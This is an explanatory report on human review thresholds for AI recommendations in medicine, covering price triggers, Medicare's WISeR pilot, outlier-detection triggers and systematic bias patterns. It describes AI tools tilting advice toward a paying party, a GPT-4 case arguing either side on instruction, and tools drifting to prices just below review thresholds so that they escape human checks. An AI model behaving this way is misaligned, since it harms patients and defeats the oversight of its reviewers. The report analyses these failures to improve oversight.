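# Human review thresholds for AI recommendations in medicine

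## What is a review threshold, and what counts as a bias pattern?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now recommends diagnoses, treatments and drugs to clinicians, and advises insurers on whether to pay. Hospitals, clinics and insurers do not have the staff to review every recommendation from scratch, so they choose which ones a person will look at. A review trigger is a rule that sends an AI recommendation to a person before, or soon after, it takes effect. The threshold is the value at which the rule applies. For example, if an insurer sends every recommended scan that costs more than $1,000 to a nurse, the price rule is the trigger and $1,000 is the threshold. Some triggers have no number, such as a rule that sends a person any recommendation naming a sponsor's product.

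AI recommendations in medicine come from very different kinds of software. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives three examples. Emergency departments use risk scores, which hospitals often build themselves and which often escape regulation. Radiology uses diagnostic tools, which are regulated as medical devices. Primary care uses generative AI, often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator oversees. Much of this software is clinical decision support, meaning it gives clinicians patient-specific alerts or advice.

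Insurers mostly buy AI for utilization review, in which they decide whether to pay for what a patient's physician has recommended. According to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, this covers prior authorization (an insurer's approval of a service before the patient receives it), checks on whether care already under way is still necessary, and decisions on claims afterwards. A few AI systems now do more than advise. In October 2026 Utah, which suspends some licensing rules for supervised trials, announced three pilots in which one AI system plans pelvic-floor physical therapy, another prescribes certain acne drugs and a third authorizes refills (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

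The reviewer is often the clinician who would act on the advice, but other people can also review it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight that an organisation divides among several people. In its radiology example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a senior colleague audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift. Pharmacists can review prescriptions, and insurers have their own nurses and physicians. The choice of reviewer matters a good deal because the treating doctor knows one patient thoroughly, while the safety officer sees thousands of patients in less detail.

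### Approving everything, seeing only some cases, or sampling afterwards

In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves every output before it takes effect. Engineers call this a human in the loop, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. In a second arrangement, the AI handles ordinary cases alone and a person sees only those that set off a trigger. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of a prostate imaging system that clears some MRI scans itself and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. In a third, the AI acts and a person reviews a sample of its work later.

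*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses "human on the loop" for both triggered and sampled review, since in both the AI can act before anyone checks. They need separate treatment here because they find different faults. A trigger finds the kinds of fault its designer anticipated. A random sample can find unexpected faults, but it leaves most patients' cases unchecked.

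One pilot in Utah uses all of these arrangements. Doctronic, a telehealth company, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Triggers apply throughout. The system must pass a case to a physician when the case's complexity exceeds a preset safety threshold, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

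Patient counts alone do not determine when the pilot can move to its next phase. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), an April letter to the state's medical licensing board, two officials wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety in one phase before it starts the next. The pilot was then still in its first phase.

Not every tool should be expected to follow this sequence. Poursoltan and colleagues say that more automation is not inherently the goal, and that for many uses human approval of every output may always be the right arrangement. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, ties the choice to risk. An organisation might only need to audit administrative tasks afterwards, while diagnostic and treatment decisions call for stronger checks in advance.

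### Why people cannot check everything

The first problem with requiring approval of every output is time. Spending one minute on each of 300 outputs takes five hours, and a minute is not enough to reopen a chart and think. For some tools, prior review is hardly possible. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of software that talks to patients directly, where no clinician is present in each conversation to approve the next reply.

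Disagreeing with an AI tool also takes longer than agreeing with it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and being liable if the tool was right. This gives a reviewer who is short of time a strong incentive to accept, and Gaube and colleagues add that some employers strengthen that incentive with productivity targets that reward fast acceptance.

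More staff would not solve this, because people are bad at watching for rare events. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses the term automation complacency for people's tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. Clinicians who rarely see an error may become less vigilant over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and miss the few errors that occur. A better tool therefore gets a weaker check. A reviewer who corrects one output in five hundred learns to expect sound outputs and gets less practice at catching errors than one who corrects one in five.

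Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Experimenters have tested clinicians for it. The bias can also delay action when the machine gives no warning. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because the system has flagged nothing.

It is less certain how strongly all this applies in medicine than the literature implies, since much of the research on monitoring comes from aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found patient-safety concerns in 31 of 140 studies, but few of them discussed the risk that automation leaves clinicians less able to notice its errors, and none followed the problem systematically over time. Still, nothing in that literature suggests that doctors are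 exempt from a limit that affects pilots and plant operators.

Requiring a person to approve every AI recommendation can therefore achieve little in practice. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* quotes the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello, who worries that insurers may be wrongly denying care for lack of "meaningful human review". Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say that for review to be meaningful, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to step in. When reviewers must check every output, time is the first of these to run short.

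### What a trigger can and cannot do

Triggered review eases both problems if the trigger is reasonably accurate. The reviewer has fewer recommendations to check, and a larger share of them are faulty, so the reviewer encounters faults often enough to keep looking for them.

This report focuses on three triggers for human review. A service-value trigger sends a recommendation to a person when the price or total cost of the test, drug or procedure is high. A deviation trigger does so when the recommendation is unlikely, given what similar patients usually receive. A financial trigger does so when the recommendation is financially connected, meaning that the tool's maker, a sponsor, the clinician or the payer stands to gain from it. Organisations already use each trigger separately, but no published scheme appears to combine all three, and nobody seems to have evaluated them together. The grouping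 is therefore a way of organising the subject and has no official standing.

Two measures describe how well a trigger and its reviewer work together. The catch rate is the share of faulty recommendations sent to a reviewer that the reviewer notices and corrects. A false alarm is a flagged recommendation that turns out to be sound. Suppose a tool issues 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them faulty. A trigger sends 100 to a pharmacist, including 12 of the faulty ones, and she corrects 9. Her catch rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and she has dealt with 88 false alarms. But the trigger missed 8 faulty recommendations, so patients received those as well as the 3 she didn't correct, or 11 of the original 20. The catch rate can be high even when a trigger misses many faulty recommendations, because it includes only those sent to a reviewer.

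Catch rates are rarely reported for real systems, because measuring one requires knowing independently which recommendations were faulty. False alarms are easier to count. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI referred 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

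Lowering a review threshold helps only up to a point. It sends the reviewer more faulty recommendations but also many more sound ones, and past some volume she stops reading. This is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient she finds stable. After weeks of such alerts, she dismisses them by reflex. The scene is a composite, not a measured case, but it illustrates why lowering the threshold alone cannot make a trigger safe.

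*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that deciding a case is simple enough to skip review is itself a high-stakes clinical decision. A patient who looks like a routine pneumonia case may have the first signs of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and a clinician in the room might notice signs that are missing from the record. This concern is strongest when the AI's own confidence determines which patients see a doctor. A rule that sends expensive treatments for review requires no such judgement about the patient, but it would miss this one too, because antibiotics for pneumonia are cheap. Such triggers reduce risk only from the recommendations they select.

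### One wrong answer and a tilted thousand

So far, a faulty recommendation has meant one that a competent reviewer could recognise from the individual case. For example, if a tool suggests amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the reviewer can catch the error by checking the chart.

A bias pattern is a systematic tilt in recommendations, towards a product or against a group of patients, that shows across many cases. For example, a tool might choose between two blood-pressure drugs, A and B, that work equally well, cost the same and have the same side effects. If it picks A for 700 of 1,000 patients, a doctor who reviews any one of those 700 prescriptions will rightly approve it, because it contains no error.

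If the 1,000 cases are spread over 100 doctors, each doctor sees ten, and on average the tool recommends drug A in seven of them. A tool equally likely to recommend either drug would recommend A in seven or more of ten cases about one time in six, so no single doctor has much reason to be suspicious. Over all 1,000 cases, such a tool would essentially never recommend A 700 times, so the pooled cases are overwhelming evidence of a tilt.

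The triggers do not help her either. Drug A is cheap and commonly prescribed, so neither a price rule nor a rule on unusual recommendations would flag it. If the maker of A had paid the tool's developer, a financial trigger would send the case to a reviewer, who would find nothing wrong with the prescription.

Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, and systemic oversight, in which someone watches behaviour over many tasks and has the system recalibrated or redesigned. They class monitoring fairness between groups as systemic oversight. Their account of monitoring also explains why effort alone will not let someone reviewing single outputs detect bias between groups. Overseers can only respond to cues they have access to, and the cue for this kind of bias is a proportion across many cases.

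A tilt toward drug A is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. The developer may have taken money to favor drug A, or the drug may appear more often in the text the tool learned from. The hospital may also have set the tool to prefer A because its pharmacy stocks it, which is harmless if the drugs are equivalent. The prescriptions look the same in all of these cases, so reviewers have to look beyond the charts to find the cause.

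Some bias patterns in medical advice disadvantage certain groups of patients. For example, if guidelines allow a follow-up visit at any time from two to six weeks, a tool could offer one group visits at two weeks and another at six without breaking the guidelines.

Other bias patterns favor a paying party. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes a researcher giving GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that answers in text), the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. Asked for a pediatric endocrinologist's view, GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment. Asked for an insurance representative's view, it gave a scientifically grounded case for refusing treatment. This is one case, and the researcher openly told the model whose side to take. In a commercial product, the reviewer may not see that instruction, and either answer would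 look reasonable on its own.

A tilt can also run towards over-treatment, as when a tool sends every borderline nodule to biopsy, or towards under-treatment, as when it always ends rehabilitation at the earliest reasonable point. A tool that favours an insurer will tend to under-treat, and one that favours a drug maker will tend to over-treat. A strong tilt will also produce some indefensible recommendations, which a reviewer can catch. She will probably correct these few as isolated mistakes, and the tilt will continue.

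## Should costly recommendations go to a human first?

The service-value trigger is the simplest of the three because it depends only on price, whether the recommendation came from a doctor or software. The reasoning is that a mistake about an expensive service wastes more money. Expensive services are also often operations or implants, which can injure a patient in ways that a blood test cannot.

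Suppose a review takes $50 of a nurse's time, she corrects 75% of the faulty recommendations she sees, and each faulty recommendation wastes the full price of the service. Review then saves money when the share of faulty recommendations exceeds $50 divided by 75% of the price. For a $5,000 procedure, that share is about 1.3%. For a $100 test it is 67%, and a hospital would already have stopped using a tool that was wrong that often. On cost alone, the nurse should review the expensive procedures rather than the cheap tests.

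Bodily risk is a weaker reason to send costly recommendations to a human first, because cost is not a reliable guide to physical danger. Warfarin, a blood thinner, costs very little but can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose, while an MRI scan is expensive but safe for most people.

### Medicare's $3,000 line for therapy

Medicare, the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, has long used spending thresholds for outpatient therapy. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, lists the current annual amounts per patient in *CY 2026 Therapy Services Updates* (2026). Once spending passes $2,480, the therapist must add a billing code, the KX modifier, to confirm that further treatment is medically necessary and that the patient's record justifies it. CMS denies claims above that amount that lack the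 code. Once spending passes $3,000, a claim becomes eligible for "targeted medical review", in which a reviewer examines the record. Physical therapy and speech-language pathology share one $3,000 allowance, and occupational therapy has its own. At $100 a visit, a patient can have 30 visits in a year before review becomes possible.

CMS used to review every claim above the $3,000 line but now reviews only some of them. Under the 2015 law that created the targeted process, reviews focus on therapists with many past denials or unusual billing compared with their peers, among other factors. The $3,000 line therefore only makes a claim eligible for human review, and the claims a person reads are selected by a second rule, closer to the deviation trigger. This saves reviewers' time, but therapists cannot know in advance which of their claims will be reviewed.

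CMS does not report how many claims it reviews or refuses this way, so its account does not show how much waste the threshold stops. However, the agency does not rely entirely on therapists' word. Auditors check the records behind claims that carry the code under an April 2026 audit topic, CMS's *0228-Therapy Claims Billed with KX Modifier, Medical Necessity, and Documentation Requirements* (2026).

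Private insurers apply a similar rule to very large hospital bills. They hold the claim, ask for an itemized bill and have someone check it before they pay. The dollar threshold varies with the insurer and the contract. This review happens after the treatment, and reviewers mostly look for billing errors, so it does little to protect the patient.

### WISeR: a list in place of a price

CMS took a different approach in January 2026, when it began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of service, regardless of cost. These include spinal steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck bones, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which are manufactured coverings for wounds that will not heal.

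Price still helped determine the list. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) told prospective contractors that a listed service should cost more than its review and have a large enough volume or dollar value to matter. But CMS also looked for services with published coverage rules, a record of overuse or fraud, and little danger to the patient from a delay.

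The list covers many people whom a price threshold would miss. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by a health-policy research organization, put the average price of a skin-substitute service at $21,200 in 2024. About 98,000 people in traditional Medicare received one that year, while about 908,000 had a listed treatment for orthopedic pain. Medicare spent roughly $2.0 billion on everything on the list other than skin substitutes, so it spent at most about $2,200 on average for each pain patient. A $3,000 threshold would probably miss most of their injections.

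A doctor who plans a listed procedure can first send the patient's records to the state's contractor, a private technology company. If the doctor skips this step, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The contractor's software compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules and may approve a request on its own, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Some state laws require the same of private insurers. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician. She can also perform the procedure anyway, bill for it and appeal if Medicare denies the claim. CMS has considered exempting doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests.

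The list determines which requests WISeR's software examines, and a person reviews those the software does not approve. If the software approves an unnecessary operation, no person reviews it unless one of CMS's later audits happens to include it.

#### How the contractors earn their money

CMS pays a contractor a percentage of the spending that its refusals prevent. For each request that never leads to a paid claim, CMS takes the average payment for that service in the region over the previous 12 months. It then subtracts a discount for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. If Medicare historically denied 3% of claims for a service as unnecessary, the discount is 3%.

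The American Heart Association put the contractors' percentage at 10 to 20%, according to Howie (2026), *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, cites released CMS documents and puts it at up to 25%. At 15%, a contractor would earn about $2,500 for refusing a nerve stimulator at KFF's average price of $17,200 (17,200 × 0.97 × 0.15), about $73 for refusing a $500 service, and nothing for approving either. Contractors therefore have the strongest reason to refuse the most expensive care. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

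CMS built in several protections. A contractor receives only one payment for the same patient, service and provider within 120 days, however many times it refuses. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year, and if an appeal succeeds, CMS takes the money back. It also cuts payments to contractors that score badly on accuracy, speed and doctors' experience of the process. According to a question-and-answer sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey, contractors also bear the cost of processing resubmissions, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

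Apart from the quality score, these protections work only if somebody contests the refusal. If a patient gives up, the contractor keeps its share, and many patients in this age group may do so. The political scientist Miranda Yaver argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) that older people are especially ill-equipped to navigate appeals, and that small rural practices often lack the staff to do it for them.

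### Delays, refusals and a 47% approval rate

Washington has the most detailed early record. Its contractor, Virtix Health, was supposed to answer routine requests within 72 hours, but answers took 15 to 20 days in April at the University of Washington's hospitals, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. The report uses hospital data and comes from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot. Across 16 hospitals in the state, procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight. The report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain who could walk again after a spinal injection. Virtix refused the injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application.

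Virtix blamed its early delays on an unexpectedly high volume of requests, according to The Spokesman-Review. CMS later ordered the company to submit a corrective plan for missing the 72-hour limit. The law firm Parker Poe points out in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) that this finding concerned speed, not the accuracy of the company's AI. Between January and March, CMS sent letters challenging four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Hanson (2026) reported this in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, using records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

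HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that one contractor in Washington had approved only 47% of the prior authorization requests it decided through March 30. That rate alone doesn't show whether the contractor was blocking needed care or rejecting wasteful requests. Doctors may have requested procedures that their patients did not need, or left required documents out of requests for procedures that the patients did need. The contractor may also have misread sound requests.

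The figure also counts decisions, and one patient can account for several. If a contractor refused every patient once and approved every patient on the second try, its approval rate would be 50%, although it had only delayed care. The rate also leaves out doctors who stopped offering a procedure because they expected a refusal.

The chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, told KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that requests get an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases in which the clinical data support approval. Because that percentage covers only the requests Humata considers worthy of approval, it can't be compared with Washington's 47%.

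Individual refusals are more informative, because anyone with the chart can check them. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told the same outlet that a refusal cited a patient's numbness even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. A clinician must review every refusal, so if these accounts are right, a clinician either did not read the records or read them carelessly. Doctors suspect that AI introduced the errors, though Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of the software inventing any. Two anecdotes cannot establish how often this happens, but they do show that a required human review can miss errors that checking the chart would catch.

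#### Fewer procedures, but which ones?

The best evidence on the pilot's effect is an October 2026 research letter in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, summarized in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash and Barnett used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, visits for spinal steroid injections fell 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other listed services fell 19.5%.

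Another comparison strengthens the case that the pilot caused the drop. CMS had planned to include some services that it then left out, and Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that their use did not change significantly. If something else had been reducing procedures in those six states, use of these services would probably have fallen too.

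The study could not determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and it found that the effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or patients may have later received injections that the backlog had delayed, in which case part of the early reduction was only postponed care. Some care also moved elsewhere. KFF Health News describes a New Jersey patient who went to the hospital for more expensive treatment before the approval for a back procedure arrived, and an Oklahoma rancher who was thinking of going to Kansas for his injections.

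Appeals would help a little. More of them are now reaching the companies that process Medicare claims, but CMS does not appear to have published how they end. Even if it did, the results would be hard to generalize, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* reports that in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. That success rate can't be applied to all the denials. Federal inspectors avoided this problem by examining denied requests themselves, including ones that nobody had appealed, and reported in 2022 that 13% met Medicare's rules. An independent check of random samples of WISeR's refusals and approvals would be far more informative than its approval rate.

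The pilot continues. A Senate motion to take up a resolution against it failed 46 to 50 in July, and CMS still plans to add more services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### Where a price rule fails

The first weakness of a price rule as a guard against bias is that price isn't necessarily related to the chance of bias. The rule would miss the tilt toward blood-pressure drug A, for example. And a hospital that reviews every expensive cancer drug may spend most of its reviewers' time on prescriptions that follow the guidelines exactly.

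High prices can also drive up spending, and reviewing individual patients won't fix that. Skin substitutes are the costliest item on WISeR's list, and KFF found that Medicare spent over 20 times as much on them in 2024 as in 2019. The number of people receiving them rose much less than that. Most of the growth came from the average price per service, which rose from $2,300 to $21,200. A reviewer can correctly approve a skin substitute for a patient's wound, and Medicare will still pay the inflated price. KFF points out that prior authorization has no direct effect on prices. CMS dealt with the price separately by setting a national rate of about $127 per square centimeter, down from an average of $1,470, and it expects spending to fall by nearly 90%.

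Cheap services also add up. Suppose a tool adds one unnecessary $40 blood test to every fifth visit at a health system with a million visits a year. The system would run 200,000 extra tests for $8 million, though no single test would come near a $1,000 review threshold. Some of the tests will give false alarms that lead to scans and biopsies, which a price rule would flag only after the questionable decision to order the test had been made. Insurers, too, have given low-cost services very little human attention. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds a case in one review process, according to KFF Health News, and Cigna defended the process by saying it covered common, relatively low-cost services.

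Anyone who knows the cost threshold for review can keep orders below it. If a hospital reviews imaging orders above $1,000, a clinic can split one $1,800 order into two $900 orders a week apart. Medicare's therapy rule is harder to avoid because it adds up a patient's spending over the whole year. But a patient can still receive $2,900 of physical therapy and $2,900 of occupational therapy, $5,800 in all, without crossing either therapy's threshold. A therapist can also pause treatment in November and resume in January, when the yearly total resets.

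With AI, this could happen without anyone intending it. If a developer adjusts a tool to favor recommendations that go through without delay, the tool may drift toward options priced just below the threshold. Each order would look ordinary, so a hospital could detect the drift only by plotting the prices of many orders and finding a cluster just under the threshold.

The most serious gap in a price rule is that it checks for over-treatment but not under-treatment. A tool that never suggests a $17,200 nerve stimulator, or that ends rehabilitation a week early, generates no expensive order and so triggers no review. An insurer whose tool tends to recommend less care could therefore apply a strict price rule and find nothing wrong. WISeR's requirement that a clinician review refusals covers part of this gap, but only for patients whose doctors requested the service.

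Review takes time, so a price rule also delays care for patients who need expensive treatment. These are often the sickest patients, and they wait even when nothing is wrong with the recommendation.

### Why use a price rule at all?

Still, a price rule has practical advantages that more sophisticated triggers lack. It needs no statistical model. Whether a service costs more than $3,000 is a matter of record, so a doctor cannot easily argue that the hospital singled her out, and a vendor cannot argue that the rule misclassified its product. An auditor can check years later whether the hospital applied it.

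A cost threshold is also predictable. A hospital can calculate from last year's orders how many reviews a given threshold would have produced. If 4% of 50,000 orders cost more than $1,000, it should expect about 2,000 reviews a year and can hire accordingly. Doctors and patients can know before an order is placed whether a reviewer will be involved. Hospitals in Washington, by contrast, complained that WISeR's refusals often lacked a clear rationale.

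A price rule is therefore a reasonable way to catch expensive mistakes in single cases, but it is poorly suited to finding bias. It would be more useful if it counted a patient's total spending over a year instead of the price of each item, and if it covered refusals of costly care as well as recommendations for it.

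## How can software tell that a recommendation departs from typical treatment?

Software can compare each recommendation with how doctors treated similar patients in the past, a method researchers call conditional outlier detection. Unlike a price rule, it can flag a treatment that a tool leaves out, because old records show how often doctors left out that treatment for similar patients. An ordinary outlier search finds unusual patients, such as someone with a rare disease, while this method finds unusual decisions, even about typical patients.

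### From old records to a flag

The computer scientist Milos Hauskrecht and his colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh developed the method to check doctors' own orders. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, start by cutting each past patient's hospital record into daily snapshots, taken at 8 a.m. A snapshot holds what the record shows at that moment, including laboratory results and their trends, current drugs and earlier procedures. The software links it to what the clinicians did over the next 24 hours. It then builds a separate statistical model for each possible action, such as giving heparin or ordering a platelet count, which estimates how likely clinicians were to take that action for a patient in that condition. When a new decision comes in, the software computes a score:

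anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient's condition)

P is the probability that the model gives the action. If the score is above a cut-off, the decision goes to a person.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 past warfarin patients similar to a new patient in age, weight and kidney function, and only 20 of them took 10 mg a day or more. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An AI tool recommends 10 mg a day for the new patient. The probability of a dose that high is 20 out of 2,000, or 1%, so the score is 1 minus that probability, or 0.99. If the hospital flags anything with a probability below 5%, a pharmacist will see this recommendation.

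Now suppose the new patient also takes rifampin, an antibiotic that makes the liver break down warfarin faster. The records include 50 patients on both drugs, and 30 of them took 10 mg or more. The probability of a dose that high is now 60%, so the software raises no flag. It can recognize that a dose it would otherwise flag is routine for this patient only if the data it reads include the rifampin.

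The Pittsburgh group's software scores each action twice, against the patient's condition before the action and again at the next snapshot, and uses the lower score. An order that looked unusual yesterday but fits this morning's blood results therefore raises no alert. The group also gave each action its own cut-off, because scores vary so much between actions that a single cut-off would have produced alerts about only a few of them. *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a short companion report, ties the number of alerts to how common the action is. If doctors give aspirin on 40% of patient-days and the multiplier is 0.05, the software may flag a missing aspirin order on 2% of patient-days.

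The method does not cover every drug, test or procedure. The 2013 study left out those that fewer than 20 patients had received, then dropped the models that predicted poorly, which removed 32% of the drug-omission models and 41% of those for laboratory tests. A hospital that relies on this trigger needs to know which actions it does not cover.

Some payers use a cruder version of this method that compares prescribers instead of decisions. Medicare, for example, flags doctors whose prescribing falls in the top quarter for their specialty and state, according to *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*. This comparison doesn't require a model of the individual patient, but a doctor with unusually sick patients can look like an outlier.

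### How often were the flags useful?

In the first test, reported in *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2007) looked only for unusual decisions about hospitalizing patients with pneumonia. Half of the cases the software flagged were truly unusual, and it found 53% of the unusual cases.

The 2013 study tested whether doctors would want the alerts. The researchers trained the software on 2,878 heart-surgery patients from 2002 to 2004 and ran it on 1,608 patients from the next two years. Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, reviewed 222 of the resulting alerts. At least two of the three reviewers considered the alert useful in 55% of cases. That share rose with the alert's score, from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest, so the score helps identify which decisions deserve a second look.

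Alerts about missing laboratory tests did best, at 66%, and alerts about missing drugs did worst, at 40%. One good alert caught an error that a price rule would have missed. A patient had taken levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital ordered a week's supply, and nobody renewed the order when the patient stayed longer.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because pairs of reviewers gave the same answer on only 59 to 80% of alerts and the researchers chose more high-scoring alerts than a working system would produce. The reviewers also read old charts at their own pace, with no patients waiting. A larger study of 24,658 intensive-care patients, *Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions* (2016), had similar results. In that study, 18 clinicians reviewed 240 alerts and judged between 44% and 71% of them correct, depending on the group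 of alerts. The companion report estimated that a live system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In a 20-bed unit that is 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them false alarms. Clinicians dismiss many ordinary alerts even when their workload is much lower.

The Israeli company MedAware sells a system that applies the same idea to prescriptions. Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran it on five years of records from 747,985 outpatients, which produced 15,693 alerts, and checked 300 charts. Three-quarters of the alerts were valid, and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, so about 56% were both. A 2020 evaluation, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors*, found that the hospitals' existing rule-based software would have missed 68% of the system's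 alerts. It also suggests that some false alarms occur because the coded data leave out information in the chart. In a sample of alerts, 92% were accurate when judged against the coded data alone, but only 80% were still valid after a reviewer had read the whole chart.

In a study published in 2019, Segal and colleagues tested the same product on a working hospital ward. Over 16 months the system screened 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts, or about four a week. The ward's staff judged 80% of the alerts useful, and 43% led to a change in the patient's orders. Sixty percent of the alerts came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, because a change in the patient's condition had made an ordinary prescription unsuitable. This suggests scoring an AI tool's recommendation again when the patient's vital signs or laboratory results change.

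Four alerts a week is a light load, but that figure doesn't show how many errors were among the other 77,735 prescriptions. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that outlier methods often reached a precision above 75%, meaning more than three in four flags were right, but that researchers had not systematically measured how many errors the methods missed.

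### What came after

Since 2021, researchers have moved from outlier detection, which learns what doctors usually prescribe, towards models that learn which prescriptions pharmacists queried or changed. Results vary widely. Hêche and colleagues list a French model, trained and tested on a total of about two million prescriptions, that found 46% of the cases in which a pharmacist had intervened. A Japanese model for doses of prednisolone, a steroid, found 95% of the doses that were later changed, but only 1.3% of its flags were correct.

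Others have tried to train software to recognize which medication changes are reasonable. In *Knowledge-Guided Local-to-Global Anomaly Learning for Longitudinal Medication Trajectories*, Ji (2026) altered patients' medication histories from two cities, making some changes that pharmacological knowledge would support and others that it would not. The model learned to separate the two kinds and identify the suspicious visit. In the first city it reached an average precision of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking, which was 2.4% better than the best competing method. But Ji had no verified errors to test it on, so the score measures how well the model finds the planted changes, which may not resemble the errors that real prescribers or AI tools make.

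All of these studies tested human decisions. Applying the method to AI recommendations is a small technical step, but the AI tool may have learned from the same records as the software that checks it. If so, the two will usually agree, even where the records are wrong. The software should still catch a misread chart or a misplaced decimal point, because those errors produce recommendations that hardly any doctor has made. It is much less likely to catch a bias that the tool picked up from ordinary practice.

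### What if usual care is the problem?

The main objection to the deviation trigger is that it treats past practice as the standard, and past practice may have served some patients poorly. If so, the software will flag good advice for review and let biased advice through.

Suppose that doctors at one hospital referred 40% of men with a certain kind of chest pain to a heart specialist but only 4% of women with the same pain. The hospital's software flags any recommendation whose probability, based on those past referrals, is below 5%. If an AI tool recommends referring a woman, the probability is 4% and the software flags it. If the tool recommends no referral, the probability is 96% and no one reviews it. The reviewer, who sees only the flagged referrals, may come to think that the tool refers women too readily.

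If the model leaves out sex and there are equal numbers of men and women, the overall referral rate is 22%, so the software no longer flags referrals for women. But it still doesn't flag the missing referrals, since 78% of all patients had none. The 2013 Pittsburgh study included sex, age and race among its model's inputs. There are good medical reasons to include age and sex, because they affect what treatment is right. Race is harder to justify, and a model can partly infer it from other information in the record.

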